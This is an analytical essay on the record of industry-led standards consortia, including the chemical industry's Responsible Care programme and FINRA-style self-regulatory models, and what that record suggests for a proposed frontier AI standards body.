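# What the history of industry-led standards consortia predicts for frontier AI coordination

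## What industry consortia are and when their rules bind

An industry consortium is a body that firms in one industry set up and run to agree on common rules or practices. Some consortia set the dimensions of a part so that different makers' products work together. Others write safety rules, such as how a chemical plant stores its solvents or how a nuclear operator trains its staff. The practice is old; merchant guilds set and enforced quality standards for their members' goods. Some of these rules came to constrain the firms that wrote them, others changed nothing, and a few served mainly to keep competitors out.

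Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier AI developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they hope to launch their own rule-making body by early 2027, without government oversight, on the model of FINRA, the private regulator of US brokerage firms. The three companies have not said what the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), could do to a firm that broke its rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that the effectiveness of a FINRA-style body for AI will depend on design choices made at the start. The history of other industries is useful here because they have already made such choices, and researchers have measured the results in some of them.

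### Technical standards and safety norms

A technical standard, such as the shape of an electric plug, makes products fit together. Firms may disagree over which shape to choose, since the losers have to retool. But once a country's builders have settled on a socket, every lamp maker follows the standard without being inspected, because a lamp that doesn't fit the sockets won't sell.

A safety norm is a shared rule meant to prevent harm. The firm that follows it bears the expense, while much of the benefit goes to others. For example, a factory might need a filter to meet a limit on what it may discharge into a river. If the filter costs $1 million a year and spares the people downstream $3 million worth of illness and spoiled water, it is worth having, but the factory pays the full cost and gets little of the benefit. The factory can save the money by signing the limit and then quietly leaving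 the filter off. It is free-riding if it does this while benefiting from other firms' precautions, for instance because they protect the industry's reputation.

*International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) distinguishes coordination problems from Prisoners' Dilemmas. In a coordination problem, such as choosing a plug design, each party does best by matching the others. In a Prisoners' Dilemma, such as limiting pollution, each party does best by defecting whatever the others do, but all end up worse off if all defect than if all cooperate.

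A rule that protects the public can still be a technical standard rather than a safety norm. When fire destroyed much of Baltimore early in the twentieth century, crews came from as far away as New York but largely stood idle because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) uses the story to show that standardisation can matter for public safety. A common hose coupling is nonetheless a technical standard, because a town that adopts it can call on its neighbours for help and no town gains by secretly keeping a different thread. In AI, a common format for reporting dangerous-capability test results would also be a technical standard. A duty to delay a release when the test goes badly would be a safety norm, and an industry's success with the format would be poor evidence that it could manage the delay.

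### From committee to regulator

Consortia differ a good deal in how much they ask of their members, and standards committees are among the least demanding. Technical experts, most of them from firms that make or buy the product, draft a specification in a working group. The draft goes through several stages of consultation and becomes an official standard if a supermajority votes for it. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which both work this way, accounted for about 80 percent of all international product standards by Büthe and Mattli's count. Anyone with a stake in the product may in principle take part, though Büthe and Mattli add that non-commercial interests tend to be poorly represented. To qualify as a standards development organisation under US law, a body must meet conditions that Competition Policy International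 (2019) lists as openness, balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. A private group of leading firms may well fail to meet several of these.

Members of a trade association with a code of conduct promise to behave in certain ways, not only to build products to set dimensions. OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) describes self-regulation as, at its core, firms agreeing to act in prescribed ways under rules they have decided themselves. A code may be backed by inspections and penalties, or members may only have to sign it. Among AI developers, the nearest existing body is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that leading developers founded in July 2023 to share safety practices and threat information.

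A certification scheme grants a mark, such as the label on timber from sustainably managed forests, to products or firms that pass a check. The mark has value only if buyers believe the check, so much depends on who carries it out. A third-party audit is a compliance check by someone who is neither the firm being checked nor a fellow member.

Self-regulatory organisations (SROs) have the most binding rules. They are private bodies that write rules for their industry and discipline firms, often under a public agency's supervision. One example is FINRA, which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. The OECD found that the state's role is strongest in financial services, where governments can make membership of a scheme a condition of an operating licence and revoke the licences of firms that break its rules. A firm can leave a trade association if it dislikes the code, but a broker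 under this kind of licensing regime would have to give up the business to leave.

### What makes a rule bind

People use the word "binding" loosely. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, covered the voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (the September 2026 accord), which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The only consequences of breaking a commitment that binds only morally are guilt and bad press, which may be severe or nonexistent.

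*The Concept of Legalization*, a paper on international law by Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, breaks the legal character of an arrangement into obligation (whether the parties are legally committed), precision (how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires) and delegation (whether third parties have authority to interpret and apply it). These useful distinctions describe the form of a rule, but a firm deciding whether to obey cares about what happens if it disobeys. For consortia, then, a norm is binding when a firm that breaks it suffers a loss it cannot easily avoid, whether or not the norm is law. By this definition, a private rule that every large customer insists on is binding, while a statute that nobody enforces is not.

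Private rules can become binding in several ways, and the most direct is adoption into law. Büthe and Mattli point out that nobody has to comply with a standard until a law or regulation uses it as a technical basis, which is common and becoming more so. In the United States, the White House budget office instructs federal agencies in Circular A-119 (OMB 2016) to prefer voluntary consensus standards to standards the government writes itself, and gives them guidance on incorporating such standards into regulations by reference. These standards are called "voluntary" because of how they are developed, but firms covered by a regulation that incorporates one must comply with it.

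A second way to make a rule binding is through a gatekeeper, a firm or body whose approval others need to do business and which can make following the rule a condition of that approval. A purchasing department that orders only from certified suppliers is a gatekeeper, and an insurer could be one too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes that the law require frontier AI developers to carry insurance, preferably through a mutual that the developers own together. The insurer would then become the central body of the industry's self-regulation, and no developer could stay out because none could operate without a policy. The proposal depends on the state, because the legal mandate would make the insurer a gatekeeper.

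Another factor is a government backstop, a public authority that can step in, or credibly threaten to, if the industry's own rules fail. The European Union's AI Act contains one. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a committee of the European standards bodies, whose members are largely from industry, develops the technical standards under the Act. If that process fails, the European Commission may issue binding "common specifications" itself. A backstop can also work without being used. The Australian Treasury's *Approaches to promoting and coordinating industry self-regulation* gives two reasons an industry would promote self-regulation: to raise consumer confidence and therefore sales, or to "head off" government regulation. A firm motivated by the second has less reason to keep its promises once it no longer expects regulation.

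A rule that burdens a consortium's members is not necessarily a good one. Even a tightly binding rule can be the product of capture, which is the use of a rule-making body to benefit the firms it covers while harming the public or rivals. The OECD lists both forms of capture among the hazards of self-regulation. Members may weaken a rule until all of them can accept it, which harms the public, or a few dominant firms may run the scheme in their own favour, with accreditation requirements that newcomers struggle to meet. An industry owns its consortium from the start, whereas capture usually refers to a regulator that gradually grows too close to the industry it oversees.

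### Two tests for a rule

Two questions sort the rules that work from the rules that merely exist:

1. Did members behave differently from comparable non-members, or from the way they themselves behaved before?
2. Who gained from the rule?

The first question is what these firms would have done without the consortium. Nobody can observe that directly, so studies compare members either with firms that stayed out or with their own past. Both comparisons have weaknesses. Members may differ from nonmembers, since clean firms may join because the rule costs them little, and dirty firms because they need the protection. A good study therefore compares plants of similar size, age and business. Comparing members with their own past avoids this problem but mixes the rule's effect with everything else that changed, such as new laws and better equipment. A finding that holds up in both comparisons deserves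 more trust than one that rests on either alone.

The second question is necessary because a rule can greatly change behaviour without benefiting the public. Büthe and Mattli give an example. In 1986 Japan's Consumer Product Safety Association, at the request of the country's young ski industry, adopted a design standard for skis that carried a consumer safety seal. No foreign manufacturer met it. The official reason was that Japanese snow was different, which made imported skis unsafe. A researcher who checked only whether skis on sale came to match the specification might have concluded that the standard had improved safety.

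Consortia themselves usually offer another kind of evidence, the share of members that comply, but a high share passes neither test. The best explanation for this comes from a dispute about treaties. By the 1990s, some scholars had observed that states mostly keep their international agreements with very little enforcement. They concluded that lapses come from vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and that help and discussion correct them better than punishment does. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed that states mostly comply but rejected the conclusion these scholars drew from it.

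A high compliance rate may mean only that the promise was easy to keep, since states seldom spend years negotiating a promise they expect to break. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75 percent has hurt her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts at home and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds about the same number, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She has missed that the under-rehearsed orchestras switched to easier music, playing Haydn instead of Mahler. States choose treaties in much the same way. Downs and colleagues therefore propose looking instead at the "depth" of an agreement, meaning how far it makes the parties depart from what they would have done without it. They suggest using the state of affairs at signing, or the trend in the years before, as a rough baseline.

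They also model how the depth of an agreement affects the enforcement it needs. Two states each charge tariffs of 100 percent, and each would like to cheat on any agreement to lower them. The only penalty for cheating is that the other side goes back to high tariffs for a while. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5 percent holds if the penalty lasts two periods. Deeper cuts need longer penalties because they raise the temptation to cheat faster than they raise the benefit of the agreement. Even the threat of ending cooperation permanently can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, including a discount rate of roughly 5 percent a period, and don't carry over to any real industry, but the relationship is more general. Shallow agreements need little enforcement, so their success isn't evidence that a demanding agreement would hold with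 equally little.

The worry about easy promises applies fully to firms that write their own rules, because they choose what to promise even more freely than states do. Firms do differ from states in having customers, courts and insurers around them, and their lapses may well come from ignorance, in which case training will help more than fines.

Another defect of declared compliance is that the member usually makes the declaration itself. Many frontier AI developers publish a safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that, under the developers' voluntary commitments, each company sets its own definition of safety, grades itself against it and decides what the grade means. An outsider therefore cannot tell from a perfect score whether the rule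 was easy, the grading was lenient or the company really changed its conduct.

The OECD's study has a similar problem. It draws on 23 cases of self-regulation in consumer markets, most of which nobody had independently evaluated, and by its own account it leaves out areas where self-regulation had not worked. It concludes that success depends on the strength of the commitments, the share of the industry covered, members' adherence and the consequences of breaking the rules. These are sensible things to look for, but without failures for comparison, the study can't prove that any of them matters.

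### The working parts of a consortium

To pass the two tests, a consortium has to get firms to join, write rules, check on members, punish breaches and reach firms that haven't joined.

A consortium has difficulty combining broad membership with strict rules. If it admits everyone, it must usually write rules that everyone can accept, which the OECD warns leads to weak commitments. Stricter rules may leave it with too few members, unless a licence or a gatekeeper puts non-members at a disadvantage.

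A consortium can check compliance through members' own reports, visits by fellow members or third-party audits. A firm that picks and pays its auditor, however, can shop around for a lenient one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore proposes an institution to oversee the auditors of AI developers, with power to revoke their credentials and, for serious violations, to fine them or refer the case for enforcement. Penalties for members range from a private letter, through publicity and fines, to expulsion. Expulsion hurts a member only as much as membership was worth, and membership in many trade associations is worth little more than the right to display a logo.

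A consortium is least able to perform the last task. *Beyond Training* (2026), which classifies ways of governing AI systems in use, concludes that voluntary governance sets a minimum standard that "binds only the signatories". This hardly matters for plugs, because a firm that makes an incompatible plug mainly harms itself. But the firm that refuses to join a safety agreement may be the one whose conduct worries everybody else. It avoids the cost of compliance, and it may also benefit if the members' good behaviour persuades the government not to regulate the industry.

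## Why rival firms set up safety bodies and why members cheat

Rival firms usually have two motives for setting up a safety body. An accident at one firm can damage the whole industry, so each firm has a stake in how careful its competitors are. Firms that expect regulation may also hope that a voluntary programme will prevent or weaken it. But neither motive gives a member much reason to keep its own promise once the others have made theirs, because even a firm that stays out of the agreement can share in the benefits.

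### A shared reputation

Outsiders often can't tell a careful chemical plant from a careless one, so they judge both by the industry's record. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) calls this a "reputation commons", which every firm in the industry depends on and any one of them can spoil. When the US government could not work out which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee towards the clean-up. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, an executive at Amoco, another oil company, complained that the public had painted his firm "with the same brush" as Exxon. After the Three Mile Island accident, the founding chairman of the US nuclear operators' safety institute called each plant's owner a hostage of all the others.

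Barnett and King measured this effect in the US chemical industry. They searched newspapers for fires, explosions and leaks at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. They kept 92 accidents, dropping those that hurt nobody, coincided with other company news or lacked important details. For the five days after each accident, they estimated how much the share prices of 735 listed firms with chemical operations differed from what each firm's usual relationship to the market would predict.

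An average accident injured three or four employees and cost the firm responsible about 1.4 percent of its market value. Other firms in the same line of business each lost about 0.15 percent, and a further 0.83 percent if an employee had died. Each firm's loss was small, but ten of these firms, each as large as the one responsible, would together lose more than it did.

Before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent. Between Bhopal and the end of 1989, the average loss was about 1.1 percent. After the industry's US trade association launched Responsible Care, a code of conduct that it made a condition of membership, the loss became negligible. The 0.3 percent figure is the least reliable because only about 4 percent of the observations come from before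 Bhopal.

Barnett and King checked whether fading memories of Bhopal could explain their result by adding the time since the disaster to their analysis, and it made no significant difference. They also found that before Responsible Care, an accident at a member of the trade association hurt other firms more than an accident at a non-member did. The gap disappeared after the programme began. This is better evidence for the programme than the timing alone, because a general change in the public mood should have affected both kinds of accident.

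It is much less clear that the plants became safer. Earlier studies had found that members cut their pollution no faster than non-members. Barnett and King suggest that the programme worked through communication. Members opened their plants to visitors, talked to local officials and responded quickly when something went wrong. Barnett and King did not measure this outreach directly, so it remains only a plausible explanation. But a firm that joins a consortium to protect its reputation wants the public to worry less, and plant tours can achieve that at a lower cost than preventing accidents.

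Non-members gained as much as members did from the calmer reaction to members' accidents, so firms could benefit without joining. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, used ten years of data from the chemical industry to test two explanations for why some joined anyway. Firms might join for a benefit that only members receive, or to sustain a programme that helps the whole industry. The evidence fitted the second. A company with a lot to lose may find a programme worth supporting even if smaller rivals contribute nothing. Large chemical firms may also have pressed their suppliers to take part, though Barnett and King found only anecdotes about this.

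### Heading off regulation

A fall in a firm's share price doesn't show whether investors expect customers to leave over its bad reputation or expect new laws to raise its costs. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, concentrate on the threat of new laws. They compare regulation to the arrival of a new competitor, which established firms can sometimes deter. Organising and campaigning for a law takes time and money, so consumers who want one will do it only if the law would improve enough on what firms already do.

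Suppose a law would be worth 70 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 30. If the firms do nothing, the public campaigns and comes out 40 ahead. If the firms voluntarily take steps worth slightly more than 40, the law would add less than 30, so campaigning is no longer worthwhile. The public ends up about as well off as if it had campaigned for the law, and the firms avoid the remaining requirements. *Self-regulation and governmental oversight* (Van Koten, 2021) cites this work as showing that self-regulation can raise welfare by avoiding a costly struggle for influence. In this example, though, nearly all of the saving goes to the firms.

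The firms can offer less when it is harder for the public to organise. If campaigning costs 60 instead of 30, voluntary steps worth a little over 10 are enough to prevent a campaign. If it costs more than 70, the firms don't need to offer anything.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases more when membership grew. But where many people join conservation groups, firms may also face choosier customers and more protests, and either could reduce pollution even if no law were likely. The result is therefore good evidence that firms respond to public pressure, but weaker evidence that they respond to the threat of legislation in particular.

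### Why a member cheats

Five firms make the same hazardous product. Each can take a precaution that costs 10 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious accident in the industry by 2 percentage points. An accident costs every firm 200, whichever of them causes it.

A firm that takes the precaution alone spends 10 and gains only 4 (2 percent of 200), so it won't do it. If all five firms take the precaution, the chance of an accident falls by 10 percentage points, and each firm spends 10 and gains 20. All five would therefore sign an agreement to take it. But once the other four have done so, the fifth is 6 better off skipping it, because it saves 10 and its expected loss rises by only 4.

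| Firms taking the precaution | Net gain to each firm that takes it | Net gain to each firm that skips it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | – |
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 |
| 1 | −6 | 4 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

Skipping saves a firm 6 no matter how many others comply, so this is a Prisoners' Dilemma. The table also shows that the agreement can survive two defectors but not three. With two firms outside, the remaining three still gain 2 each and may carry on, while the outsiders gain 12 each without complying. If a third firm leaves, the last two lose money by complying, and the agreement collapses.

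To deter a member from cheating, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must exceed the 6 that cheating saves. If the consortium catches 30 percent of cheats, the penalty must be above 20, which is twice the cost of the precaution. If it catches only 10 percent, the penalty must be above 60. If the harshest penalty is expulsion, membership must be worth that much to the firm, not counting the benefit of a safer industry, which the firm would enjoy even as a non-member.

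The members could instead threaten to abandon the precaution themselves if they catch anyone cheating. The cheat would then lose the 10 a year it gains when everyone complies. With a 30 percent chance of detection, its expected loss is 3 for each year of suspension, so the suspension would have to last more than two years to deter anyone. Suspension would also cost each honest member 10 a year and make accidents more likely, so a cheat might reasonably doubt that the others would carry out the threat. A fine has the advantage of falling only on the firm that broke the rule.

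The accident record does little to reveal cheats. A firm that skips a precaution adds 2 percentage points to the yearly risk of an accident, or one extra accident every fifty years on average. It could probably put off its maintenance for a decade without an extra accident. The consortium therefore has to inspect plants to check that the precaution is in place.

The example exaggerates the temptation to cheat, because real accidents usually hurt the firm responsible more than its rivals, as Barnett and King's share-price figures show. If a firm expected to lose 500 from its own accident, the precaution would save it 10, just enough to cover its cost. Cheating is the biggest problem where the damage spreads widely or the firm responsible can't pay for all of it.

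The five firms are also identical, unlike real ones. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists adverse selection and moral hazard alongside free-riding as obstacles to self-regulation. Adverse selection means that a programme attracts the wrong firms, such as careless ones that want the protection of the other members' good reputation. Moral hazard means that a firm takes less care once it has that protection.

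### Why honest members still set the rules too low

Suppose the consortium stops all cheating. The accident also costs the public 1,000, on top of the 200 it costs each firm. The members are considering a stronger precaution, which would cost a firm another 25 and cut the risk by another 2 percentage points.

The five firms together lose 1,000 in an accident, so each firm that takes the stronger precaution saves the group 20. The precaution costs 25 per firm, so the consortium would vote it down. If all five firms took it, they would together spend 125 and gain 100, but the public would gain another 100, leaving society 75 better off.

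Better inspections would not help here, because the members already comply fully. The vote will change only if what the members stand to lose changes. If courts made them pay for more than a quarter of the public's losses, for example, the stronger precaution would save them more than 25, and they would adopt it. The threat of government enforcement can have a similar effect.

### How a threat can raise private enforcement

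*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models that threat in financial markets, where the US government leaves part of the policing of fraud to self-regulatory organizations (SROs). In the model, a customer hires a broker to make an investment but can't see how well it did, so the broker can report a falsely low return and keep the difference.

The broker will be honest if someone investigates poor results often enough and punishes lying. Otherwise, the customer must offer a success fee large enough that the broker earns more by reporting a good result than by hiding it. The fee must be larger when investigations are less frequent.

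The players move in this order:

1. The SRO chooses what share of poor results it will investigate and how heavily it will punish fraud.
2. The government sees that choice and decides how many further investigations to carry out itself.
3. Customers work out the smallest fee that will keep a broker honest and decide whether to invest. Those with a better use for their money stay away.
4. The investments succeed or fail, the brokers report the results, and the SRO and the government investigate as planned.

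In the model, the SRO maximises the welfare of its member brokers, while the government maximises the welfare of customers. Left alone, the SRO investigates less than customers would like, because rare investigations push up the fees that brokers earn. It doesn't cut investigations as far as it could, since high fees drive some customers away. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that control over enforcement gives brokers market power even if they otherwise compete with one another. No broker in the model commits fraud, because the fee is always large enough to prevent it. A count of fraud cases would therefore make the SRO look very effective, even though customers pay for its lax enforcement through higher fees.

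The SRO also has to account for the government, which will step in if the SRO investigates less than the government wants. Government investigations cost more than the SRO's, and customers bear the cost, so some of them leave. The brokers then face the strict policing they wanted to avoid and have fewer customers as well. The SRO does better to investigate just enough that the government has nothing to add. The government then investigates nobody, but its power to do so determines how much the SRO investigates.

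In *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, Van Koten and Ortmann (2014) worked out payoffs for a simplified model with three levels of investigation. An investigation costs the self-regulatory organization 10 and the government 40.

| SRO investigates | Brokers' payoff without a government | Government's best response | Brokers' payoff with a government | Customers' payoff with a government |
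|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 67% | 8 | 6 |
| 32% | 17 | 32% | 10 | 9 |
| 67% | 11 | None | 11 | 13 |

Without a government, the SRO chooses 32 percent, which gives its members 17 and customers 7. With a government in the background, it chooses 67 percent, which gives members 11 and customers 13. The SRO prefers 67 percent to the middle option by only 1, so a small change in the numbers could alter its choice.

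A government is less of a threat when investigations cost it more. When Van Koten and Ortmann raised the government's cost of investigating from 40 to 55, the level that the SRO had to reach fell from 67 to 54 percent. The brokers' payoff rose from 11 to 14, and the customers' fell from 13 to 11. An industry therefore gains if the agency that might regulate it lacks the staff or expertise to investigate cheaply.

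They also tested the game on 168 people in a laboratory in Prague. In the last few of ten rounds, 50 to 60 percent of pairs reached the predicted outcome, compared with the 11 percent expected by chance. By the end, participants playing the government nearly always made the best response. Those playing the SRO had more trouble because they had to anticipate what the government would do. All participants could see the payoffs in a table, which no real industry has when it tries to predict how a government will react.

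### Where the model may fail

In DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty's model, the government sees how much the SRO really investigates before making its own decision. In practice it may see only an announcement. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, showed that the result then fails. If the government trusted a promised investigation rate of 67 percent and did not investigate, the SRO could quietly investigate at 32 percent and raise its members' payoff from 11 to 17. The government therefore ignores the promise and investigates for itself, and the SRO does nothing. The brokers get 8 and the customers 6, both less than if the government could have relied on the SRO's promise.

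Van Koten tested this version on 216 people, and 75 to 85 percent of pairs reached the bad outcome in the last few rounds. He proposes a fairly modest remedy, in which the government checks that the SRO carries out its announced policy and penalises the SRO if it doesn't. The government need not write the SRO's rules or repeat its investigations.

The government must also be willing to carry out the threat. In the model it always is, because it cares about customers and investigating makes them better off. A real agency may have other priorities, or may have grown close to the industry. The model's results barely change if the government gives brokers' welfare some weight alongside that of customers. But if the government lost interest, the SRO would go back to 32 percent.

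Private investigations may also displace other kinds of discipline. A later paper by DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (2007), considers customers who can punish a broker through the broker's reputation. It finds that an SRO's investigations can crowd out these penalties, so brokers gain and customers lose. A customer who would otherwise have dropped a broker after a run of poor results may leave the matter to the SRO.

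The model fits physical safety less well than it fits fraud. In the model, an investigator always discovers the truth, but engineers may disagree about whether a plant is safe enough. More importantly, an investor who distrusts brokers can keep the money in the bank, and the fear of losing such customers makes the SRO do some policing even without a government. People who live downwind of a chemical plant aren't its customers, so they have no business to withdraw. An industry body that protects them has less reason of its own to be strict, so its strictness depends more on the government's threat.

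## Verifying compliance: Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code of conduct, shows what different kinds of compliance checks can achieve. In the United States, member firms graded themselves at first, but since 2005 they have needed a certificate from an outside auditor. US law also requires most sizeable plants to report their toxic emissions every year, whether or not their owners belong to the programme, so researchers can compare members with non-members.

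### From a statement to a condition of membership

Responsible Care began as a one-page statement of good intentions that the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote in 1979. A dozen members signed it in 1983 (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, *Responsible Care*, 2004). When the association asked the other members to sign, several balked because their lawyers feared that after an accident, a judge might use the statement to decide whether the company had been careful enough.

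Large firms had reason to continue with the programme. A Dow Canada survey had found that people within six kilometres of its plants had opinions about Dow itself, while those farther away judged it by the industry as a whole. In 1984 a poll showed wide public distrust of chemical companies, and the Bhopal leak added to the pressure. Partly in response, the Canadian association that year made commitment to its existing statement a condition of membership and asked members to audit the safety of their plants. Its leaders also hoped to forestall regulation, since the government was reviewing its law on toxic substances.

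The association then had company experts draft six detailed codes, covering a chemical's life from research to waste disposal. A panel of 12 unpaid outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates, reviewed the drafts. Each code went through six or seven versions before the panel and the association's board agreed on it.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the US trade association now called the American Chemistry Council, launched its own version in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. A leak in West Virginia in 1985 had shown Americans that the danger exposed at Bhopal existed in the US too. According to von Knebel's *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, the association tested every part of its publicity campaign before unveiling it in 1990. It stressed a "commitment to improve performance" because that message had done best in polls and focus groups. Nash,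 who has catalogued the environmental codes of US trade associations, observes that such codes appear in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

### How members graded themselves

The US programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. They specified which functions a firm should perform and which specialists it should employ, but let it set its own targets. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a firm could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

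Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the association. The association wrote in one of its publications that companies "move at the pace that's right for them". Its policy was to expel any firm that persistently ignored the programme, but it expelled none in the first decade. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

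Outsiders found that members were failing to keep even simple promises. The codes required members to make their safety and environmental policies public, so in 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an advocacy organisation, telephoned 192 members' plants with nine questions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 percent responded and that 17 percent of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question. In 1996 the association began sending staff from other chemical companies to review members' management systems, but these reviewers did not look for breaches of the law. When the advocacy group repeated its calls in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

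Canada's association checked its members more strictly. It required them to report their emissions starting in 1993 and introduced external verification in 1994. It still punished members very rarely, and by the late 1990s it had asked one company to leave, for neglecting public outreach. In 1995 Tioxide, then a member, received the largest penalty imposed under Canada's federal environmental law up to that time. Programme officials said that keeping such an offender damages the programme's credibility, but expelling it ends the other members' influence over a firm whose conduct still affects their reputation.

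### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox tested the US programme using emissions reports from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. About 1,500 firms owned these plants. The programme had 130 of these firms as members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Members were large, so they owned roughly a third of the plants.

When adding up each plant's emissions, King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They based the weights on the size of spill that the government treats as an emergency. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, with a separate estimate for each line of business in each year. A plant's score was the difference between this estimate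 and its actual emissions.

Members' scores improved more slowly than non-members'. Members might have differed from non-members in ways that the data did not capture, so King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. The difference between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant, but few firms had joined or left during the period, so this check relied on few cases. They concluded that the programme had probably not sped up members' improvement, and were more cautious about whether the programme had slowed it.

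The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1989, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. A member that looked only at its own falling emissions could easily have credited Responsible Care for them. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may even have helped non-members to improve, by turning critics' attention towards them.

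### Why dirtier firms joined

King and Lenox found that members tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than other firms. Members also polluted more than other firms of their size and type. Lenox attributes this partly to the legal protection that membership offered. After an accident, a member could argue in court that it had followed the industry's accepted practices and so had not been negligent. This protection is most useful to firms that expect accidents, and the programme had no way to screen them out.

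A programme can attract heavy polluters and still work. They have the most to learn, and may have joined for advice on cheap improvements that cleaner firms had already made. If so, they should have improved faster than similar firms outside the programme, but King and Lenox found no sign of this. They also found that the mix of members stayed fairly stable, and did not find dirty firms joining in large numbers after 1990 or clean ones leaving.

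Because firms choose whether to join, simply comparing members with non-members can make the programme look better or worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, criticise King and Lenox for not fully solving this problem. They also distrust the output figures that King and Lenox used to estimate plant sizes in some years. A plant whose output fell by 20 percent was supposed to report a ratio of 0.8, but might enter 8 or 80 instead.

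Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's solution relies on companies joining on behalf of all their plants. If political pressure over a Dow plant in New Jersey leads Dow to join, its plant in Louisiana enters the programme too, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Researchers can therefore separate the programme's effect from the reasons for joining by using the characteristics of a company's other plants to predict membership. The method fails if cleaner technology at one plant makes it cheaper to clean up another, because the other plants then affect pollution directly. For companies with only one plant, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger instead used factors such as whether the company belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

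Their final results, published in 2013, cover 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of that decline. An earlier version of the study, with fewer plants, had found no reduction on average and, in some calculations, an increase of 7 to 9 percent in air pollution per employee. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution.

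### Fewer accidents at the same plants

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a very different result for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents* covers 2,963 plants over the same years and counts the 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Firms had to report these accidents to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator.

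Members' plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at non-members' plants. More dangerous plants may have been more likely to belong, so this comparison could make the programme look worse than it was. To correct for this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used a federal rule that made firms cut certain hazardous air pollutants. Firms that released a lot of these pollutants had to clean up anyway, so the programme's pollution code added little to their costs and they were more likely to join.

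The correction works only if the firm's mix of pollutants did not affect accidents in some other way. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that equipment for burning off or absorbing fumes does nothing to prevent falls or a dangerous build-up of pressure. But if refitting a plant to cut its fumes also made it safer, the estimate would overstate how much Responsible Care improved safety.

They estimated how often accidents would have happened at members' plants with and without the programme:

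| Accidents per 100 member plants a year | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| All reported accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Accidents related to the codes or to chemical processes | 6.70 | 0.95 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 |

The programme thus appears to have prevented about 69 percent of all reported accidents, but this estimate is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds, and the estimate for fatal accidents isn't significant at any of them. The figures also imply that, without the programme, accidents related to the codes or to chemical processes would have been more common than all accidents together, which is impossible because they are only some of the total. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated each row separately, and each estimate has a wide margin of error.

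When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they found 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year. Given the members' actual accident rate, this would be a fall of a little under a third. Membership probably made plants safer in this period, but the gain may have been much smaller than two-thirds.

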